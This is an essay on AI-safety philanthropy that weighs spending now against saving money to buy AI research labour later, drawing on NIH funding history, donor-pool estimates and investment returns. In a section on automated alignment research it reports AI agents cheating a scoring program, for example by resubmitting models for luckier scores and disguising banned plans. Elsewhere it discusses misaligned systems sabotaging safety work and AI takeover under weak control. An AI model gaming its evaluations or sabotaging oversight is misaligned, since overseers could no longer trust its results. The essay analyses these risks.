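The value of learning depends on how much a small trial can reveal. Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten approaches to choose from. One does three units of good per $1 million and the others do one, but the funder can't tell which is which. Spreading the money evenly produces 120 units. If the funder instead spends $1 million on each approach, identifies the best one and gives it the remaining $90 million, the total is 282. Spending $50 million on the trials would lower the total to 210. Learning can therefore be a strong reason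 to start early, but it is a weak reason to spend much of the money early. This example ignores diminishing returns and assumes that the trials identify the best approach, which is optimistic for most safety research.

Funders do not automatically learn how to spend well by spending more. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) estimates that the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has grown a thousandfold in real terms since the Second World War, while knowledge of how best to spend it has increased very little. He wants the agency to test different ways of choosing projects, possibly with randomised trials.

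Cotra found a similar weakness in Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2015 to 2022. Most decisions rested on whether the applicant seemed to be a good researcher who cared about safety, and few rested on an argument about how the research would help. She later ran a much narrower programme, which made $25 million in grants for tests of how well AI systems can act on their own, and she set out in advance what a good test would look like. She accepts that a critic could say the same effort would have funded twice as much work across ten areas. A funder that wants to learn from its grants may therefore have to make them more slowly.

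MacAskill agrees with much of this. As Manifund quotes him, he divides a donor's money between ordinary giving, investment, and spending now so that the donor can give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the last will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary giving has much the same effect, because it creates organisations and gives donors practice. This is truer of grants that leave behind trained staff and methods than of a grant for a single policy report.

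MacAskill and Manifund agree that preparation should start now, but disagree about how much money it can use. MacAskill puts today's good opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks there is room for far more, and suggests election spending, buying Hampshire College, or giving $100 million to its own regranting programme. These examples show that a donor could easily spend the money, but not that it would do much good. Manifund would also receive some of it. Election spending supports Manifund's case best because elections have fixed dates, but it isn't research spending.

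### How fast can a field absorb money?

The budget of the NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After consumer-price inflation, it grew 76%, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Because biomedical research costs rose faster than other prices, the budget could buy only 66% more research.

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that the NIH made 47% more awards in 2003 than its average for 1995 to 1998, and that the average grant was 23% larger after inflation. Together these account for nearly all of the 83% real increase in the budget, with about a third of the increase going to larger grants. Applications rose by 43%, so the agency still funded about 30% of them. By these measures, the field absorbed the money within five years.

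It did so mostly by hiring people who were already trained. New PhD students take too long to qualify, so much of the growth in postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a PhD) came from people trained abroad, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. AI safety is a small field with few trained researchers elsewhere to hire, though it could recruit from the rest of machine learning.

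Evidence that the larger budget produced more science is harder to find. *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?* (Sachs, 2007) looked for a jump in biomedical publications from US laboratories, but found that they kept growing at a steady rate. Hur and colleagues used national surveys of postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003, and found that postdocs stayed in their posts longer after the budget rose. The number of papers they published or presented did not change significantly overall, although postdocs from abroad with permanent residency did publish more. The surveys asked about the previous five years, so the 2001 answers partly describe work from before the increase. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effects of other changes.

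Jacob and Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest this is because researchers who miss out on one grant often find money elsewhere. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a whole field would lose if its total funding were smaller.

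Freeman and Van Reenen concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that the quality of research may have improved. They still think slower growth would probably have produced more science, because the cost of expanding rises faster than the size of the expansion. Opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

### What happens when the money stops growing

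A rapid expansion causes trouble even if the budget never falls. Freeman and Van Reenen treat the number of scientists as a stock to which recruits add each year and from which some people leave:

scientists this year = recruits + (1 − share who leave) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and loses 5% a year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five equal annual steps, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year, so about two-thirds of the openings disappear just as the largest groups of trainees are looking for jobs. If the expansion took twenty years, recruitment would peak at about 148 a year before falling to 100.

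After the doubling, the NIH budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stopped growing. By 2007, it could buy 10.9% less research than in 2004. The table shows what happened to R01 and equivalent grants. R01s are the agency's standard awards to individual scientists and their teams.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
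| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

In 2006, the NIH made fewer of these awards than before the doubling began, although its budget was nearly twice as large in cash terms. Applications kept rising because researchers who feared losing their laboratories submitted more proposals. They also had to rewrite them more often, and the share of successful first-time applicants who won with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* warns that such competition may push scientists towards safer topics. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that the number of applicants rose from about 60,000 in the five years to 2003 to almost 90,000 in the five years to 2015, while about 27,500 received grants in each period.

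Sampat calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and would prefer gradual, sustained growth. But it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the rapid increase and how much from the cuts.

If a funder with a fixed fortune front-loads its spending, the field will boom and then face a cut, unless other donors take over. If transformative AI arrives during the boom, the cut may not matter. If it arrives later, the field will have organisations and trained people whom nobody can pay. A funder that saves everything for a late burst still causes the problems of sudden growth, but the burst may come so close to transformative AI that the later cut does little harm.

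AI safety went through a small version of this in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed. Its foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, many of whom feared they would lose it. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency support. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks, with little time to look closely at any of them. A funder with reserves can evidently act quickly when the applicants already exist.

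Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that universities put part of each grant into a fund that supports researchers when budgets level off. A safety funder could keep a similar reserve for the organisations it has helped build. This is a reason to save some money even if investments grow slowly.

### When money arrives too fast

Rapid spending can also damage a field during the boom. In a conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the risk that overspending attracts grifters or distorts the field. Ord worries that a movement that grows too quickly might change its core values or become more likely to collapse.

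A second surge of NIH money gives some evidence on the quality of extra projects. The 2009 economic stimulus gave the agency $10.4 billion, and NIH figures show that almost $9 billion of it funded 21,581 projects. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared projects that the agency could fund only because of the stimulus with projects from its regular budget. On average, the regular projects produced more publications, and those publications had more impact. Many of the differences were specific to R01 grants.

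Park and colleagues take the results as a sign that the NIH chooses projects broadly in line with its mission. An agency that funds its best proposals first should get weaker results from additional money. The stimulus also provided funding for only two years, which may explain part of the gap. Gowder describes a smaller comparison of grants to healthcare companies. On most measures, the 479 regular awards did about as well as the 19 stimulus awards, or only slightly better. With only 19 companies in one group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

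These studies show ordinary diminishing returns, which is a milder problem than the one MacAskill and Davidson raise. A weak project wastes its own grant, but a large influx of money might also make existing work worse, for example by drawing good researchers into whatever is easiest to fund. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. A young field may be at more risk than biomedicine because it has fewer experienced reviewers. If grantmakers rely on whether applicants seem to care about safety, as Open Philanthropy often did before 2023, larger sums will give more people a reason to say they do.

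Annual budgets made the problem worse at the NIH, because its staff were under pressure to spend the money before each year ended. A foundation can avoid this by carrying unspent money into the next year, as long as it doesn't judge its staff by how much they give away.

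## Could saved money buy more research from AI systems later?

Research spending is hard to increase quickly, mostly because organisations grow slowly and experienced researchers are scarce. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a funder could buy AI research labour by paying for computing or model access instead of salaries. A dollar saved until then might buy far more work than a dollar spent today, and nobody would have to be hired or trained first.

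Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought that in a few years AI systems might do better work than most of the people it funded, and that most of the money should then go to API credits, which pay for the use of a developer's model, or to renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models. She and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed holding billions of dollars to spend very quickly when an intelligence explosion starts.

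In their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson say that AI systems that can truly substitute for human labour would remove the hiring bottleneck. They add that a donor could direct AI researchers to neglected fields, including biodefence, information security, interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside) and armchair subjects such as population ethics.

Stein-Perlman is more tentative. He thinks donors may have about thirty times more money for AI safety than organisations in the field can use. He sees only two uses that might absorb almost any amount. One is AI labour, though he calls its value very uncertain. He still advises philanthropists to spend more now, assuming total funding will grow.

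Money could buy far more research labour from AI systems than from people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid roughly $4 an hour in model access for an AI researcher and $150 an hour for a human one. At those prices, $1 billion buys about 125,000 working years of AI labour or 3,300 of human labour. This price gap is a reason to use AI labour today wherever it works. Waiting to buy it pays only if it gets better or cheaper still.

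### What AI researchers can do now

Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and then the agent tried again.

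The score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for later testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

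Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Still, starting the agents from a human idea made little difference to their results, which suggests that they did not need an expert to give them a direction.

A smaller trial was closer to what a safety funder would want later. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The authors describe the study as early, and two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

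The results are much worse for open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but because they were unpublished, the agents are unlikely to have seen the answers.

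The two studies are consistent if AI systems are best at research where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked. Cotra expects this, because developers can train a model directly on such feedback. She says much AI safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so AI systems could help with it early on. They may be much worse at moral philosophy, negotiation or policy design. That would limit how much they could help with MacAskill and Davidson's armchair subjects, which need no laboratory but have no quick test of a good answer. Cotra suggests that AI systems that are good at AI research could help build others that are good at these subjects.

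Chen and colleagues' agents also needed good tests before they could start. When the agents worked on only one test, their methods did not generalise. A funder who expects AI labour to improve should therefore consider paying people to build more and better tests now, which would raise the value of the money it saves.

### Errors that more labour won't fix

A large budget could pay for AI systems to check one another's work, but they can all miss the same errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest AI researchers could produce convincing results that contain serious errors. Important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so both people and AI systems might overlook these errors and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe.

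If each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of spotting an error, five reviewers miss only about 3% of errors. But if half of the errors are ones that no reviewer can spot, at least half get through even with a thousand reviewers. Funding the research may even do harm if a developer releases a dangerous model because the results looked reassuring.

Cheating is easier to catch when the rules are clear. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to search 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the test format in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitor found.

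AI systems that do research may also be too similar to one another. The agents used the same basic approach in 98% of their attempts to fix sycophancy. Greater variety was not associated with better scores in this experiment, so the similarity may have done no harm. But on a problem that needs an unusual idea, a thousand copies of one model could be much less useful than a thousand different people.

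### What a finished result costs

Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The price per token can fall while the price of a finished task rises. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a new model uses thirty times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much. The higher price may still be worth paying if the older model could not do the task at all. Cheaper tokens help a funder who needs only the quality available today, but they may not help one who always needs the best model available.

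Tokens are also only part of the bill. A rough formula for research is

cost of a usable result = (model access + experiments + checking) / chance that an attempt succeeds

In the table, which uses invented numbers, each attempt costs $20 in model access, $30 in computing for experiments and $150 for an hour of an expert's time. One attempt in ten succeeds.

| Change | Cost of an attempt | Cost of a usable result |
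|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $2,000 |
| Model access is free | $180 | $1,800 |
| Experiments are ten times cheaper | $173 | $1,730 |
| Checking is ten times cheaper | $65 | $650 |
| Half of all attempts succeed | $200 | $400 |

Free model access saves only 10%, while better research cuts the cost by 80%. Chen and colleagues' method was cheap partly because a program did the checking and the experiments were small. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model access, and 150 half-hour training runs would add $225 for 75 hours of GPU time, at an assumed $3 an hour. If each run needed 100 GPUs for a day, the training would cost over $1 million, and the price of the agents would hardly affect the total.

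Money may buy better answers as well as more of them. James Tillman, in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by Forethought (2026), argues that some recent models keep improving on a task when they use far more computing on it than they used on any task in training. He considers what would happen if it made economic sense to use 100 or 10,000 times as much. A funder could then put a large sum into one important question. Tillman thinks models can keep improving more easily where they can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity, so the extra computing may not help with the questions on which agents fail today.

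If research gets cheaper, a later dollar buys more of it, but so does everyone else's. Under logarithmic returns, each addition is worth less as the total grows, so the two effects can cancel out. But Cotra's view of AI companies suggests that other people's safety research may not grow as fast. She imagines a company whose AI systems can do the work of 100,000 very capable people, but which assigns the equivalent of perhaps 100 to safety. In that case, the research an outside funder buys would be far more valuable.

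### Will the best models be for sale?

Cotra sees two ways a funder with plenty of money might fail to get enough AI labour. A company that is well ahead of its competitors might keep its best systems for itself and sell weaker ones that are just good enough to stay ahead. Or it might sell its best systems at a very high price, because it could otherwise use the computing power to train its next model.

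An AI company that doesn't sell its best model gives up profits, which is hard to explain to investors when rivals are close behind. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expected the leading companies to be within about a month of one another at the start of an intelligence explosion, and AI labour to be for sale to anyone who could afford it. She was very unsure what would happen after that.

She worries that the gaps between companies will widen as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a company one month ahead has a lead of about 6%. If it doubles every month, the same head start makes the company's systems twice as capable as its rival's. The leader then has more to gain from secrecy and is less threatened by competitors. Funders who plan to buy AI labour should therefore be ready to buy it early in the intelligence explosion, since access could get worse just as the systems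 become most useful.

Commercial pressure to sell access also protects funders less when a company holds back a model because it is dangerous. A system that could do excellent security research might also be able to break into computer networks, so its developer might offer it only to a few approved customers. Extra money would not help a funder without approval. A safety funder might get special access by arranging it in advance, but that takes contacts and a good reputation as well as money.

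Access to an AI system that can do research may not be enough if the research concerns a company's newest model. Chen and colleagues trained small models that anyone can download for their main experiments, but their trial on Opus 4.8 required an early version of the model and a way to train it, which ordinary customers don't get by paying for tokens. Outside funders may therefore find it easiest to buy research on open models and general methods, but may then have to persuade companies to use the results.

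### Protecting savings against expensive computing

Cotra suggests addressing the price problem by owning assets that rise in value when computing does. A funder could buy shares in Nvidia, which designs GPUs, or in other companies exposed to AI. It could also buy GPUs, rent them out in normal times, and use them for its own research when an intelligence explosion starts.

Suppose a funder saves $100 million when AI labour costs $4 an hour, so the money could buy 25 million hours. The price then rises to $40 an hour.

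| How the funder held its money | Value after the price rise | Hours it can buy |
|---|---|---|
| All in cash | $100 million | 2.5 million |
| Half in assets that rise tenfold | $550 million | 13.75 million |
| All in assets that rise tenfold | $1 billion | 25 million |
| All in shares that rise threefold | $300 million | 7.5 million |

A funder gains from waiting only if its investments grow faster than the price of the AI labour it wants to buy. An AI boom that multiplies the value of AI shares may also raise the price of the computing this labour runs on, which weakens the usual argument for saving. Tillman expects developers to add to the demand by spending huge sums on computing for single tasks as they race towards particular goals.

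The hedge can also fail if demand for AI collapses. A funder's shares might lose 90% of their value while AI labour falls only to $2 an hour. The $100 million in shares would then be worth $10 million and buy 5 million hours, compared with 50 million if the funder had kept the money in cash.

The value of GPUs follows the price of computing more closely than shares do, but chips age and need buildings and electricity. They are also useless for research without a good model to run on them. Cotra notes that the funder might have to make a deal with a developer to run the latest models on its own chips. Otherwise it could use open models, which may be weaker than the best private ones. None of these investments helps the funder get a company's models if the company refuses to sell access at any price.

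### Spending billions in a few months

Cotra's plan needs a period of at least six months or a year in which AI systems are very useful for safety work but people can still control them. If capable systems became uncontrollable within days or weeks, there would be no time to spend the money. The order in which AI systems gain abilities could also be a problem for the plan. They might become extremely good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, or learn to design dangerous viruses before they can help defend against them.

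Large sums are hard to spend well in a short window, even if the AI systems are good. To spend $10 billion in six months at $4 an hour per agent, a funder would have to run about 570,000 agents day and night, and that much demand would probably push up the price. If one person could supervise a hundred agents, the funder would need about 5,700 supervisors, so hiring would again be a bottleneck unless AI systems did the supervising too.

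Experiments also limit how fast the work can go. Chen and colleagues used half-hour training runs, which let an agent try one idea after another. They warn that harder faults may appear only after a model has been working on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If each round of testing takes a week, a six-month window has room for 26 rounds, however many tests run side by side. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can skip the others. Public decisions and physical projects with long lead times would still be slow.

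Someone also has to decide to spend the money. Wiblin imagined being a donor who sees signs of an intelligence explosion but hesitates for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, which Cotra found entirely plausible. She thinks the decision would be easier if AI systems had already transformed the foundation, perhaps by giving its AI team the equivalent of 1,000 staff instead of 45. She worries more that AI systems might become excellent at mathematics and some kinds of safety research while still being bad at grantmaking. The foundation's staff would then have little first-hand sense that it was time to spend.

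She recommends that funders start small and early, keep testing whether AI systems can do the work that funders pay for, and record spending on AI labour separately to see whether its share is growing as fast as the systems improve. Open Philanthropy was already buying model access for many grantees. If AI systems turned out to be especially good at mathematics, she would consider moving technical grants towards mathematical research.

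A funder could also repeat the test from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* on its own grantees' unpublished projects, with the grantees as judges. Each trial would cost thousands of dollars, which is little compared with the billions at stake. By running trials regularly, the funder would learn which kinds of research AI systems can take over and gain some of the real-world practice that MacAskill fears no amount of AI thinking can replace.

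### Would people still be in control?

Manifund objects that MacAskill's plan describes a world in which people have already lost influence. It quotes his suggestion that a donor could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". To Manifund, waiting until AI systems are even more capable and then giving them hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend the money and expand the use of AI for good causes while people still have some power and some control over AI.

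The objection is strongest against handing over the foundation itself. Buying research gives up much less control if people choose the questions, set the tests and decide what to do with the results. Chen and colleagues' agents worked within such limits, but these are hard to keep when a funder must spend billions in months. Cotra describes the same dilemma for AI companies. Checking everything the AI systems do slows the work, but checking less may give the systems enough power to take over. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which aim to get useful work from AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will be good enough for early systems.

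Saved money may also be worth less for alignment research than it seems, because it buys the most when AI researchers are trustworthy, and in that case much of the alignment problem may already be solved. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI researchers are trustworthy. If they are, a saved dollar buys 100 units of research, each worth only 0.02 because little remains to be done. If they aren't, each unit would be worth 1, but the dollar buys no research that anyone can rely on. The saved dollar is therefore worth 1 on average. Multiplying the average amount of research (50 units) by the average value per unit (0.51) would overstate this as about 25.

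A funder might try to avoid this by saving for other problems, such as biodefence. Wiblin suggested that people who think alignment is fairly easy could use AI systems for everything else. Cotra replied that a misaligned system would have reasons to sabotage that work too. For example, a system that might later threaten people with a biological weapon would do a poor job of helping them defend against one.

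Part of the disagreement is about which futures matter most. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's post, suggested in a discussion of it that MacAskill expects the futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in how good they are. Steering towards the best of them could then be worth more than preventing extinction, and how to do that might be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun. This makes saving more reasonable for someone who is less worried about an AI takeover. The objection still applies to a donor whose main aim is to prevent a takeover, because that donor needs the research before anyone has to trust the AI systems that would do it.

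## Will invested money outgrow the money other donors bring?

MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving rests on cheap AI research labour and on an investment return of 10 to 100 times. The return, which they discuss in their Forethought conversation, assumes that the market has not priced in transformative AI. But the good that a dollar does depends on everyone's total spending, so a funder also has to ask how fast other donors' money will grow, given that much of it is already in AI companies.

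### What a tenfold return would take

Growing money tenfold requires a return of 26% a year over ten years, or 58% a year over five. Growing it a hundredfold requires 58% a year over ten years, or 151% a year over five. Stein-Perlman claims that a good investor can expect more than 100% a year. At 100%, about $2 billion today would fund grants of $1 billion a year for eight years.

Some investors have already had returns like these. Anthropic's valuation rose from less than $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Early shareholders gained somewhat less, because a company's valuation also rises when it sells new shares. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market at about $1.5 trillion. A funder who bought at that price would get a tenfold return only if the company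 reached $15 trillion. A hundredfold return would require $150 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. That isn't impossible if AI greatly enlarges the economy, but most of the easiest gains have already been made. Smaller companies have more room to grow, though the funder would have to pick the right ones.

A commenter on Manifund's post objected that if such returns were easy to get, anyone who knew how should start a rival to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. Manifund replied that obvious choices, such as Anthropic and Nvidia, had done far better than the market over the previous couple of years. The commenter owned as many such shares as possible, but thought it was a mistake to treat their future returns as known. The past returns suggest that investors used to underestimate AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether investors still do.

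### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

Share prices combine guesses about profits, competition and risk, so it is hard to tell from them what investors believe about transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, proposed looking at interest rates instead. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth early, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. In the simplest version,

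real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to a person. Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1% a year, consumption grows by 2% a year and nobody expects extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If people came to expect 11% growth, it would be 12%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%.

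When Chow and his co-authors first made this argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They saw two possible explanations. Transformative AI might be unlikely within that time, which would remove MacAskill and Davidson's reason for expecting a tenfold return, or markets might be badly underestimating it, which would support their reason.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) is an academic version of the argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a later version of the paper compares countries and finds that real rates tend to be higher where growth is higher. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relation, but they looked at shorter-term rates or measured inflation differently.

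Even if markets are underestimating future interest rates, the obvious bet is on rates going up, for instance by borrowing for decades at a low fixed rate. AI shares are a less obvious choice, because higher rates make distant profits worth less today. Suppose a company's profits in ten years will be ten times what investors expected, but the annual rate at which they discount those profits rises from 5% to 25%. The profits are then worth only about 1.7 times as much today as investors had thought.

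Andrews and Farboodi tested how bond markets react to news about AI, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The formula predicts that yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with a shift towards earlier predicted dates for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

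Taken literally, the formula implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange for good news about AI to make people expect less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. The gains from AI might go mostly to wealthy people, who save a lot and buy safe assets, or AI might improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer.

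In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted an earlier draft of the paper and answered the title's question with "No". The July 2026 version, which covers more releases, concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since the releases move the prices of assets with no direct link to AI. Yields fell in both versions, so it is mostly the interpretation that changed.

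Theory does not settle which way interest rates would move either. In Maresca (2025), households that expect transformative AI compete to build up wealth, which could push interest rates up well before the technology arrives. In a newer model by the same economist, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen, for example, if AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of bonds expect to be worse off. Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more now to afford them.

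Low long-term rates are therefore weak evidence that investors have overlooked transformative AI, and weaker evidence that AI shares are underpriced. But a funder may be able to expect high returns even if the market prices shares correctly. In Maresca's newer model, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20% a year. At 20%, money grows about sixfold in a decade. Shareholders earn that extra return for taking risks that other people want to avoid, so a funder could expect it only by taking the same risks.

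### How much could a funder lose?

Anthropic's first weeks on the market give some idea of those risks. The company sold its shares at $83, but the first public trade on 19 November was at $111.50. Anyone who bought then had lost 27% by the close on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The price fell as low as $73.85 the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Nine days later, on 4 December, it had risen 71% from that low to about $126, the price given in an automated report, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

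Buying shares in several AI companies gives limited protection against losses, because the shares tend to fall together. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Nvidia and several other AI and chip companies fell by at least 2% before trading opened on the day after the listing, while South Korea's main share index fell 4.7%. Eight of the ten largest US listings of the year were already below their offer price.

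How much a funder should mind these risks depends on how much of the field's money it provides. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of growing a hundredfold and a 90% chance of losing nine-tenths of its value. On average it grows tenfold. A small donor to a field with plenty of other money can reasonably judge the investment by that average, because the value of each extra dollar it grants barely falls as it gives more. For a funder that provides nearly all of a field's money, with logarithmic returns to grant spending, putting everything into this investment would be as bad as losing 80% for certain. Such a funder would do best to put in about 10% of its money, which is worth as much to it as a certain gain of 17%.

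### When other donors own the same shares

Manifund accepts that AI investments could do very well but thinks philanthropic funding will grow faster. Few donors who expect transformative AI within a few years keep all their money in cash. Many already have their wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI and have promised to give it away, but have not yet been able to sell. When a funder's AI shares rise in value, these donors' shares tend to rise too.

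Jeff Kaufman, who writes as jefftk, works through a case without any investment growth. Others will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. With logarithmic returns to each year's funding, in millions of dollars, the total benefit is

all this year: log(1.2) + log(10) = 2.485

half each year: log(1.1) + log(10.1) = 2.408

all next year: log(1) + log(10.2) = 2.322

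Moving $100,000 from next year to this year adds 9% to this year's funding and takes away only 1% of next year's. Holding back any of the gift would make sense only if savings grew more than eightfold over the year, and holding back all of it only if they grew 12.5-fold.

The example assumes that other donors will give the same amounts whatever Kaufman does, and that the extra money will arrive. If others might instead give only $1 million again next year, giving everything now would still be best as long as the chance of the larger sum was at least 19%. If his savings would double by then, that chance would have to be at least 65%. Kaufman warns that Anthropic could fail, that its staff might have to wait a long time to sell their shares, or that they might want to fund different things.

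It also assumes that each year's benefits add up, as in the flow model. In a stock model where nobody needs the results before the end of next year, both plans bring total funding to $11.2 million and do equally well. Early money would then be better only if it helped the charity prepare for the larger budget, which Kaufman also expects.

He wrote in December 2025, when one forecasting site's median date for Anthropic's listing was June 2027 and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months before that date, at five times that valuation.

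Manifund's example adds investment growth. A donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. But Manifund assumes that another $100 billion a year in potential donations is held in AI shares, which will also grow tenfold. The donor's $10 billion would then be only 1% of a pool of $1 trillion a year.

Most of the loss from waiting in this example comes from the huge increase in giving. If nobody's shares grew, $1 billion would still be about 1% of a pool that had risen to $100 billion. Tenfold growth doesn't make up for that increase because the other donors get it too. The example therefore depends on how much new money is coming, how soon its owners will give it away, and whether they will fund the same things as the donor who waited.

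It also assumes that the others keep their AI shares. People whose wealth is nearly all in one company have good reason to diversify. Suppose half of the other donors' money moves into assets that double while AI shares grow tenfold. Their pool then grows sixfold. A funder who kept its AI shares would have ten times as much money, but its fraction of the total would rise by only two-thirds.

Manifund's reply applies to one donor among many. If all donors wait and their money grows tenfold, the field can buy ten times as much. A donor who owns a large part of the coming money is closer to the single funder that the spending models assume, and has less reason to worry that other donors' money will make their own share insignificant.

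### How much money is coming?

At an event in July 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, roughly estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected with Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it the foundation's (Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*). He thinks it is not crazy to assume that they will spend 10% a year, or $40 billion. That is about what five Gates Foundations would spend in a year, but less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States.

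Berger calls both numbers highly uncertain, because they depend on the value of two volatile companies and on how quickly new donors get started. The political theorist Rob Reich, speaking at the same event, thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Rich people often give their money away slowly, but donors who expect a world of abundance within ten years have a strong reason to spend before it arrives.

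Most of this money will not go to AI safety. Stein-Perlman estimates almost $100 billion for safety alone, mostly from Anthropic, compared with the roughly $1 billion that safety nonprofits now spend each year. He says another reasonable person puts the figure at $40 billion, and that the two of them had not discussed why they differ. He made his estimate before Anthropic's listing, using valuations from that time.

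The news site TechCrunch has made a more detailed estimate for Anthropic, which UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises. At a share price of about $95, it consists of

| Source | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion |
| Shares that employees have pledged to charity | $23 billion |
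| Shares that Anthropic will add to match those pledges | $53 billion |
| Total | $156 billion |

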